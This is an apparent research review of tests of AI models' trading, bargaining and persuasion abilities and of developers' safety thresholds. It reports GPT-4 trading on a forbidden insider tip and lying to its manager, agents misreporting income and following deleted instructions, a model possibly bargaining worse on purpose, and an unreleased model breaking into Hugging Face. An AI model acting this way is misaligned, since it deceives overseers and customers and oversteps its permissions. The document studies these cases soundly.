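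*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this kind of memory by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual US shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could have been chance.

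However, remembering the past didn't seem to improve the model's forecasts. When Wang gave it recent prices and news for a share, its forecasts were no better with the company's name than without it. This is reassuring, but Wang tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

Badly matched dates can give a model information from the future, even if it remembers nothing about the period being tested. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date. If a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the US market closes, such a backtest lets the model buy at the 16:00 price, which was set before the news came out. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade in 2026 when news was matched by date. It lost 0.07% per trade when Wang held back each headline until the minute it was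 published and traded at the next opening price.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found these errors in some financial papers, which had leaked test data into training or had chosen short test periods when prices were rising.

The simplest way to avoid leakage is to test a model only on months after its training data ends, but this leaves little data, and a newer model may need a new test. Hiding company names makes older data more usable. Wang replaced names with codes such as S01 and dates with day numbers, and rescaled prices to start at 100, though a model might still recognise a famous crash from its shape. Live trading prevents leakage completely, but a model released next year can never take the same test. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) also reports that the same model can make drastically different trades from one run to the next, so a single live result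 is unreliable even as a measure of that model.

### Three tests from late 2025

Three research teams tried these remedies, all with simulated money. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used past data from after the models' training. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) used live prices, as did *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark called Agent Market Arena.

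| | StockBench | LiveTradeBench | Agent Market Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | March–June (82 trading days) | August–October (50 trading days) | August–September |
| What the models traded | 20 large US companies | 15 US companies; 10 Polymarket contracts | Tesla, BioMarin, bitcoin and ether, each separately |
| Traders | 13 models | 21 models | 5 models in 4 set-ups |
| Comparison | Holding all 20 shares equally: +0.4% | None in the main results | Holding the asset, such as Tesla: +46.9% |
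| Returns | −2.8% to +2.5% | Shares: +1.8% to +6.3%; Polymarket: −57.6% to +20.5% | Tesla: −38.7% to +40.8% |

In StockBench, eight of the 13 models earned more than the index, although the paper's abstract says that most struggled to. The largest lead was 2.1 percentage points, which is less than the 3.9-point standard deviation across three runs of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The ranking also depended on the period. Every model did worse than the index from January to April 2025, when prices fell, and better from May to August, when prices rose. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place in the first period to first in the second. StockBench charged nothing for trading, which favours models that can trade every day over an index that never trades.

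All 21 models in LiveTradeBench made money on shares. When so many different traders succeed at once, the likeliest reason is that shares went up, and the main results include no index to check this against. GPT-4.1 did best, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Over 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, its t-value was

2.64 × √(50/252) ≈ 1.2,

which is unremarkable for the best of 21, even before subtracting what the market earned.

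The models also bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on events such as a ceasefire or a recession. Seventeen of the 21 lost money there, including GPT-4.1, which lost 34%. A model's Sharpe ratio on Polymarket was almost unrelated to its Sharpe ratio on shares. Its return on shares was also almost unrelated to its popularity on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

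Yu and colleagues argue that the models weren't guessing at random. To test this, they recalculated each model's returns as if it had acted on its decisions several days late. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2 points, so the models were probably responding to current information. On shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference, as one would expect if the timing of the models' decisions added nothing to returns.

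Agent Market Arena separated the model from its set-up, the software that gives it a memory, a trading style or a team of simulated analysts. Qian and colleagues conclude that the set-up mattered more. In the clearest case, a set-up that imitated a hedge fund produced identical returns with all five models (−29.15% on Tesla, +23.70% on BioMarin, −9.09% on bitcoin and +39.66% on ether), so the choice of model evidently had no effect on its trades.

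The pattern was less consistent in a set-up modelled on a trading firm, where GPT-4.1 lost 38.7% on Tesla while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 21.9%. None of the 20 combinations earned as much on Tesla as holding the share would have. The best of them had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, but Tesla's own was 6.00, so most of that figure came from the share's own performance rather than from the trading.

### Contests with real money

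In Nof1's contest, Alpha Arena, six leading models each received $10,000 in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrencies without human help. They traded perpetual contracts, which let a trader bet on a price rising or falling without owning the currency. The first season lasted just over a fortnight. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
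|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together they lost about 30% of the $60,000. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63%.) The balances were also very unstable. DeepSeek was up by more than 35% a few days into the season, according to Blockhead's *AI Models Battle in Live Crypto Trading Competition* (2025), but it finished up only 5%.

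ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* reports that the next season moved to US shares, with $320,000 spread over several parallel competitions. According to the website Aigazine, Grok 4.20 won by returning 12% in two weeks, while most models lost money. Qwen3 Max, which won the first season, had only $5,953 of its $10,000 left shortly afterwards. Neither victory is good evidence of skill, because even a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would have an expected t-value of only 0.2 after two weeks.

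Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report a much larger record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, which describes two trading systems they built. In the first, members of the public funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency in February and March 2026. The same model, Qwen3-235B, managed every account and traded 12 "memecoins", tokens that usually have no business behind them. After 21 days, the median account had lost about half its value, and only 16.2% of accounts had made a profit.

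Fees may explain much of the median loss. Every trade cost 2.3%, so exchanging the whole balance 30 times would halve it even if prices never moved. The accounts averaged more than 80 transactions. The organisers also periodically eliminated the weakest token. The median loss is therefore a poor measure of how the model would do in an ordinary market.

The second system, which ran from June 2026, lost money even when Barton and colleagues excluded fees. Its agents traded about 100 perpetual contracts at live prices, mostly with simulated money. In the week to 15 August, 15% of active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human amateurs on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost everything and quit.

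The losses were partly due to poor risk control. The agents typically took positions five times as large as their stake, in both calm and turbulent markets. The exchange forcibly closes such a position when losses have nearly used up the stake. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest markets and 4.3% in the most turbulent. The size of the positions depended mostly on a risk setting the user chose, which fits Qian and colleagues' finding about set-ups.

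### Do newer models do better?

Wang's study, published in November 2026, is the most careful test so far. Six models chose among the stocks of 56 large US companies in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. They could change their holdings once a week and paid realistic trading costs.

In 2026, the best model earned 8.1% on average in the runs with hidden names, compared with 12.1% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In 2022, all six models lost less than that fund, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. In 2020, they sold near the market's low. On average, they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its lowest point in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

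None of the 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha. Only a very large alpha would be detectable in a single year, so the average over all runs is more informative. That average was −2.3% a year, with a confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same industry. The models' real trades ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, compared with the 50th expected from no skill.

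The news didn't help the models earn more either. All five models that traded regularly preferred companies with good news, but by the time they could buy, the price usually already reflected the news. In further tests, two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or attached them to the wrong companies. A simple rule that followed price trends earned 19.0% in 2026, more than any model's average.

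Repeated runs showed that a single result is weak evidence of a model's trading ability. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

Wang tested small and medium-sized models, so the strongest ones might do better. Barton and colleagues found some evidence against this when they replayed 416 situations from their second system with three models, including Anthropic's much more powerful Claude Fable 5. There was no measurable difference in the quality of the decisions, although Fable 5 cost $204 to run and the cheapest model $8. But the replay covered only seven days of cryptocurrency trading, so it is weak evidence about longer-term investment. Models have also done poorly with options, which are contracts whose value can change much faster than the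 share price. In *LiveOption* (2026), typical returns were negative in every task.

The best evidence that language models can make money by trading comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026). From April 2025, a model searched the web every day and rated each share in the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand of the largest US companies. Buying the 20 highest-rated shares gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.43 and an alpha of 0.184% a day. Leakage can't explain the result, because the model made every prediction in advance. Trading costs would have used up less than a tenth of the alpha.

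The paper appeared in January 2026, so the record covered nine months at most, and the t-value for the return was about 2.43 × √0.75 ≈ 2.1, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the result depends on looking at the top 20 shares. The advantage shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included more, and the lowest-rated shares did no worse than the market. The alpha also adds up to about 46% a year, which would put the model among the best investors in the world. An estimate that large from such a short record will probably shrink with more data.

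The two studies could both be right. Chen and Pu's model searched for new information every day on a thousand companies, many of which few analysts follow closely. Wang's models received at most three headlines per company, once a week, about some of the most closely watched companies in the world. For now, a single promising record of less than a year is weaker evidence than Wang's repeated runs. The 2026 results as a whole give little reason to think that models can reliably beat the market.

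### Breaking the rules for profit

A model under pressure to make money may also cheat, as some did in the vending-machine simulations. In the best-known trading example, in 2023, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a struggling firm. A colleague tipped it off about an unannounced merger. Its manager had made clear that trading on such tips was forbidden, but GPT-4 usually bought the shares anyway and then gave the manager a different reason for the purchase.

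Apollo used the scenario again in 2025 with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, to see whether software that reads a model's internal activity could detect the deception. Both models are now old. The scenario may also appear in the training data of current models, so repeating it today might test recognition more than honesty.

Barton and colleagues recorded a more ordinary problem in actual use. Agents in their second system reported income from a type of payment that the simulated accounts never received. In 31 of its 32 positions, one of these agents kept following instructions that its owner had deleted. These look more like errors than deceit, but they would still mislead a customer who relied on the agent's own account of its trades. The researchers calculate profits from the record of trades and ignore what the agents report.

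### When thousands of traders use the same model

Even a skilled model could lose its advantage once many people used it. Suppose a share is worth £105 but trades at £100, and each purchase raises the price by a penny. The first agent to buy a share gains £5. If 1,000 agents notice at once and each buys one share, the price climbs to £110. The early buyers gain, the late buyers overpay, and the average gain is almost zero.

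Something like this happened in Barton and colleagues' first system. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same memecoin within an hour, peaking at 441 purchases a minute. Of the 908 accounts that had bought it on its launch day, 82 still held it when the researchers checked, and 89% of those were losing money. The accounts also tended to sell together, with at least ten selling within the same ten minutes on 3,878 occasions.

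Memecoin markets are tiny, and a thousand small accounts would barely move Apple's share price. The effect would matter for large companies only if AI agents managed far more money. Using different models might not prevent the effect, since models from several developers in Wang's study all favoured companies with good news.

Most trading tests can't detect this problem, because they run one agent at a time against prices that don't respond to its trades. LiveTradeBench, for example, assumes that an agent's trades have a negligible effect on prices. This assumption is reasonable for a single account, but if a company sold a successful agent to 100,000 customers, their combined trades could move prices enough to eliminate the profits the test showed.

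## How far can the results be trusted and compared?

A model can score highest in a persuasion study, do moderately well at bargaining and lose money in a trading contest. Its abilities may be that uneven, or the tests may differ too much for their results to be meaningfully compared. The tests described so far follow six designs.

| Design | What it isolates | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
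| Randomised trial with people | The effect of a conversation on those who have it | Whether anyone would have the conversation unpaid | About £2.80 in pay for a 14-minute chat |
| Field experiment | The effect on people going about their lives | Effects too small to detect in noisy conditions | Up to $32 per person in the eight-week UBI study |
| Simulated audience | Differences between persuaders facing the same artificial listener | Whether people would react the same way | Little beyond running the models |
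| Match between models | Which model does better against the other | How either would do against a person or a tougher opponent | Little beyond running the models |
| Comparison with a theoretical optimum | How much of the available gain a model missed | Anything outside the rules of the game | Designing a game simple enough to solve |
| Live market | Performance on events nobody could have memorised | The difference between skill and luck | Years of waiting |

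The pay in the first row assumes a political conversation like those run by Hackenburg and colleagues, at £12 an hour. It looks small, but the total rises quickly when a researcher wants to tell similar models apart. With an SD of 25 points, a margin of error of 1 point requires about 4,800 people in each group:

1.96 × 25 × √(2 / 4,800) ≈ 1.0

Two groups of that size would cost about £27,000, or about £10,000 if the researcher adjusts for people's opening answers and these correlate with their final answers at 0.8. Simulated people are tempting because they would cost far less.

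### OpenAI's early persuasion tests

OpenAI has described several persuasion tests in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One used posts from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. Models replied to the posts, and human raters judged how persuasive these replies were compared with those of forum users. The score was the probability that a model's reply would be rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. In OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), GPT-4o and the o1 models scored about 80–90%. OpenAI counted only scores above 95% as clearly superhuman.

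This score doesn't measure how much anyone's opinion changes. A model could score 90% with replies only slightly better than the usual ones, and the usual forum reply isn't written by an expert.

OpenAI also had people compare politically persuasive texts from different generations of its models to rank the models against each other. Two further tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, had no human participants. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and asks GPT-4o for some of its $100 in imaginary money. The model is scored on how often GPT-4o pays and how much it pays in total. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4.5 received payments far more often than earlier models, partly by asking for just $2 or $3, but OpenAI's deep research models collected more money overall. In MakeMeSay, the model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without noticing the trick, and is scored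 on the percentage of attempts that succeed. GPT-4.5 scored 72%, 10 points more than o3-mini.

These tests are quick to repeat, but they measure GPT-4o's gullibility as well as the other model's skill. People's gullibility can also change. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested MakeMePay and other scenarios on people. Participants who had first role-played a language model going through training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than a control group.

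### Can simulated people replace real ones?

The best evidence for using AI models to simulate human participants comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 answered each experiment as a cross-section of Americans might have. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.85 in an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and the correlation stayed high for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended. However, GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

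A high correlation across hundreds of very different experiments doesn't show that a model can rank similar treatments. Predicting which of two chatbots will be 2 points more persuasive is probably much harder than predicting that a strong argument will beat an irrelevant one. Correlations were lower in a second archive, which contained 15 megastudies that each tested many treatments side by side, though experts did no better than the model.

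Models that imitate people's answers realistically can still misestimate how much a treatment changes those answers. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models imitate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions. But their estimates of the treatments' effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error and about as large as the average persuasive effect in *Levers*. Across countries, the rank correlation between the models' error on individual answers and their error on effects was only 0.10.

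The simulations' errors were largest for behaviour. Among real participants, climate beliefs were weakly correlated with action (0.11), but in GPT-4o mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39. A study using a simulated audience might therefore have missed the petition study's finding that the chatbots best at changing opinions weren't the best at collecting signatures.

All three models were small, and newer ones may do better. But more capable models weren't necessarily better at imitating people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used AI agents to complete various tasks. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than the real ones.

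### Judges and customers who are too easy to please

Using a model to judge arguments is simpler than simulating a whole conversation, but the results aren't much better. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

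κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, which means it was right 58.9% of the time. The worst was right about 54% of the time.

Some of this error is unavoidable, because one person's reaction is hard to predict and the poster may never have read the unsuccessful reply. But the models' choices matched each other much more than they matched the posters', so a panel of models would not remove their shared biases. The models tended to choose replies that stayed close to the original post, although replies with new material were more likely to persuade people. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals.

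Simulated customers have a different fault: they stay interested too long. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents at a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. A model read each sampled conversation up to a certain point and wrote the parent's next message. Another model then classified both this message and the real one.

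Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulated parent asked about the price where a real parent wrote "Busy". After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. Training a sales agent on the simulated customers would reward it for pushing too hard. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made it more resistant on average, but too resistant when it played parents who eventually paid.

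Such faults can change which persuader looks best. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models with a program that only repeated that the statement under discussion was true, or false. The program came second of the six with an ordinary simulated listener, and first when the researchers told the listener how its beliefs were connected. In one case, the program shifted the ordinary listener's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments shifted it by less than one.

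The program came last against a third listener, which assigned explicit probabilities to a set of linked beliefs and updated them after each message. This result is more plausible, but the third listener was only slightly better at reproducing how particular people's beliefs changed, in a comparison that Moore and colleagues call a pilot.

For now, simulated people are useful for finding faults in an experiment and discarding weak prompts before paying for human participants. They can also make a human trial more precise. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes methods that combine predicted answers with real ones. The gain in precision may be modest. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), the gain in a Swedish dataset was equivalent to at most 15% of the real sample.

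### Refusals and weak prompts

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that it didn't try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measures how much a model tries to persuade, whether or not anyone changes their mind. A second model reads each message and rates the attempt from 0 to 100.

A model's average persuasive effect depends on how often it agrees to argue as well as how persuasive it is when it does. If a model argues for a harmful policy in 40% of conversations, moves people by 10 points in those, and has no effect in the rest, its average effect is 4 points. A model that always argues for the policy and moves people by 6 points will score higher, although it is the weaker persuader. Something similar happened in Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments, where GPT-5.2 came last at promoting conspiracy theories because it usually argued against them.

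A willing model can also score too low because of a poor prompt or a lack of tools. GPT-5 did when researchers told it to concentrate on facts, and Claude did in *PieArena* when it had no planning software. A low score is therefore better evidence of what a model did under one set-up than of what a determined user could get from it.

### The choice of opponent

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same scripted opponent, which stops a model from scoring well just because its rivals are weak. But their results still varied across six versions of the opponent, and most models got their smallest share of the surplus against the version that used hardball tactics.

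The mix of opponents can even decide who wins. In this invented example, two models bargain with soft and tough opponents:

| | Share of surplus from soft opponents | Share of surplus from tough opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 40% |
| Model B | 60% | 55% |

If a fraction s of the opponents are soft, model A has the higher average only when

70s + 40(1 − s) > 60s + 55(1 − s),

which means s > 0.6. A tournament full of soft opponents would therefore put A first, and one full of tough opponents would put B first. Reporting results for each type of opponent separately would let a company look up the type it expects to face.

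Tests with people have the same problem. The AI's lead over random members of the public was nearly twice its lead over elite debaters, so a claim that AI is "better than humans" is hard to interpret without knowing which humans it was compared with.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested might behave more honestly than it would with a customer, or take the task less seriously. There seems to be no direct evidence of this in persuasion, bargaining or trading, but two results from 2026 show that behaviour can change with the setting. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several models refused to say whether to launch a strike but took part once the researchers described the decision as a move in an academic game. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to manipulate people, it used about twice as many manipulative tactics with simulated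 participants as with real ones.

Neither result proves that a model recognised it was being tested. Gemini may just have been responding to different replies. But an unusually patient customer could be a clue that the conversation is simulated.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this would probably distort measures of propensity most, because the model can avoid lying during the test. It can't bargain better than its ability allows, though it could deliberately bargain worse. Researchers could check for these effects by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test.

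### Is there one general ability?

If all these scores reflected one general ability, developers could skip many of the tests and rely on an ordinary benchmark. Few studies have directly checked whether they do. The table gives the closest published results.

| What researchers compared | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena score and return on shares | Rank correlation 0.05 | 21 models |
| LMArena score and return on Polymarket | Rank correlation −0.38 | 21 models |
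| Sharpe ratio on shares and on Polymarket | Correlation near 0 | 21 models |
| Bargaining with invented prices and with Amazon prices | Rank correlation 0.90 | 11 models |
| Changing opinions and collecting signatures | Correlations 0.05 and 0.18 | 15 and 8 versions of a chatbot |
| Training computation and persuasion | +1.59 points per tenfold increase; +0.32 among commercial models | *Levers* |

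The only strong correlation is between two versions of the same bargaining test, which both use the same scripted opponent. It shows that the test gives consistent results, but not that a model that bargains well is good at anything else.

The trading figures, from Yu and colleagues, are too uncertain to rule out a general ability. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, and −0.38 is compatible with zero. Noisy scores also pull correlations towards zero:

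observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Low reliability makes the correlation between two tests look weaker than it is. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9, a short trading contest has a reliability of 0.1, and the true correlation between them is 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18. In LiveTradeBench, OpenAI's o3 had the second-best return on shares and the second-worst on Polymarket, which could easily be luck.

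Researchers don't seem to have published a correlation between models' persuasiveness and their scores on a general benchmark. The table uses training computation as a rough substitute, but it is a poor guide to which commercial model will persuade best.

Bargaining results look similar. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini was far behind the newer models, but the ranking of the newer models didn't match their general reputation. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google, got 64.0% of the surplus, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 60.6%.

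General ability therefore probably helps up to a point, after which post-training and bargaining habits matter more. This would explain why the same model can do well in one field and badly in another. Qwen3 Max, for example, won the first Alpha Arena season, but as a seller it got the smallest share of the surplus of any flagship model in Liang and Xu's study. Two weeks of trading is weak evidence, though, so this contrast may mean little.

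A better study would run the same models on all of these tests, repeating each test enough times to make the scores reliable. It would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

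## How do developers and regulators rank these abilities against research skill?

The leading developers have written safety policies for deciding whether a new model's abilities, such as unusual persuasiveness, should affect its release. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards before the company releases it or, in extreme cases, continues to develop it. Developers regularly test for abilities that have a threshold, and a high score can delay a release. They may also test for other abilities, but their policies don't require them to act on the results. The choice of thresholds is therefore a rough guide to which abilities a company considers most dangerous.

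### OpenAI's first list

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework policy (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in each. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

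The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a high rating for persuasion meant roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent", and that the top rating, critical, meant content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Current models are far below the critical level. In the more successful of the two petition experiments, chatbots raised the signing rate by about 20 percentage points, mostly among people who already supported the cause. It is harder to say whether a model that out-argues elite debaters counts as a "change agent", because experiments don't measure anything that corresponds to the phrase.

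OpenAI's recent models had reached medium risk for persuasion by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI removed the persuasion category that month.

### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which had previously been part of model autonomy. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

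- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI has or can build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could already do the same harm, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
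- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

The clearest case is a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Testers can check whether the model solves the laboratory problems that would stop a novice. An outbreak could kill thousands of people, and that harm would be irreversible.

The danger of self-improvement is less obvious, because faster research harms nobody by itself. OpenAI is concerned that new abilities and their risks could appear faster than the company could find and control them. It calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and sets two thresholds for it.

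A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model to a specified security standard. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is progress like that from o1 to o3 in four weeks. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

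### Which criteria does persuasion fail?

OpenAI says persuasion risks don't fit the criteria, but doesn't address each criterion separately. It stresses its definition of severe harm, so severity is probably the main reason. A campaign that swung a national election could do great damage, but there is no accepted way to express that damage in deaths or dollars.

Persuasion experiments give mixed evidence on the other criteria. Researchers can measure a persuasive effect quite precisely, but an effect measured minutes after a paid conversation doesn't closely track what a hostile campaign could achieve, which depends heavily on how many people it reaches. Although propaganda is much older than AI, a harm can still be net new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost. AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, which no human propagandist could do, but the estimated saving per persuaded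 voter is modest so far. Most of the effect on opinions fades within months, which makes the harm look reversible, although an election result stands even if voters return to their old views.

Persuasion therefore has a weaker case than weapons do, but not clearly a weaker case than self-improvement. For self-improvement, OpenAI accepts that an ability can cause harm indirectly, by making other dangers worse. The same reasoning could apply to a model that persuades an engineer to switch off a safeguard.

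OpenAI's 2025 framework has a second list of research categories, for abilities that don't yet meet the five criteria but could contribute to severe harm. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI's definition of this ability includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving away access or information. Another category covers models that undermine their own safeguards, including through deception. The framework therefore still covers persuasion as a means to other harms, but no longer covers influence on voters and customers.

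### OpenAI's alternative and its critics

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three other ways of handling persuasion. OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules for how its models should behave, and the company restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need solutions across society, and supports technical standards and state laws on content provenance, which help people find out where a picture or video came from.

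Provenance labels might help against a fake video, but they are unlikely to weaken a chatbot's arguments. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no detectable difference to persuasion. Investigators can catch a network of fake journalists, but they are less likely to catch a company that makes its own chatbot quietly favour one side, because each conversation looks ordinary.

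The objection from thezvi concerns future models. He accepts that society should deal with moderately persuasive AI, but argues that no response by society could cope with a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything. He also argues that a company should start measuring such an ability long before it becomes dangerous, since that is what a preparedness policy is for. This argument doesn't depend on today's effects being large, and OpenAI's reasons for the change don't really address it. OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear and radiological risks, which it also stopped tracking in 2025. It would then have kept working on tests without committing to a threshold.

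According to Fortune (2025), some safety researchers praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion. OpenAI says it continues to study its models' persuasive abilities, but the framework doesn't require it to test them before a release. Outsiders can therefore no longer count on seeing each new OpenAI model take the same persuasion tests as its predecessors.

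### The rewrite announced in August 2026

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two events behind OpenAI's latest revision. An unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a framework combining monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security throughout training and release. The announcement doesn't mention persuasion.

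OpenAI had apparently not published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by early November. It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. Its *Safety* news page lists an updated Model Spec on 29 October but no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. The April 2025 decision on persuasion therefore seems to stand, and nothing OpenAI has announced about the rewrite suggests that it will bring persuasion back.

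### Google DeepMind adds a threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The level covers models with "powerful manipulative capabilities" that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen during interactions with the model and result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

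This definition covers only harm that comes from interactions with the model, so a flood of AI-written posts that people merely read would probably not count. It also covers only misuse, so a model that manipulated people for its own ends would presumably fall under Google DeepMind's separate rules on misalignment. The definition gives no figure for a "substantial" change, so outsiders can't tell from an experiment whether a model meets the definition.

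Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new tests for this risk that include human participants. The company says these tests are based on the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues. It still called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

That conclusion is compatible with Gemini's large effects on investment choices in those studies, because the participants were dividing imaginary money between fictitious funds. The experiment can't show how such a result would carry over to people's actual pensions, for example, so testers applying a threshold that requires severe harm have to judge that themselves.

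Google DeepMind also has thresholds for machine-learning research, which apply to models that could speed up AI development to potentially destabilising levels. When a model reaches any threshold, the company reviews the evidence that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level before releasing the model to the public. It is stricter about advanced research skill, for which it also does this review before large-scale use inside the company. One reason is that a model can accelerate research without leaving the company, whereas a manipulative model does most of its damage once the public can talk to it.

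The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps both kinds of threshold and adds lower "tracked" levels in some domains, meant to reveal less extreme risks earlier. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the company classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but groups research skill with misalignment.

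### Anthropic and accelerated research

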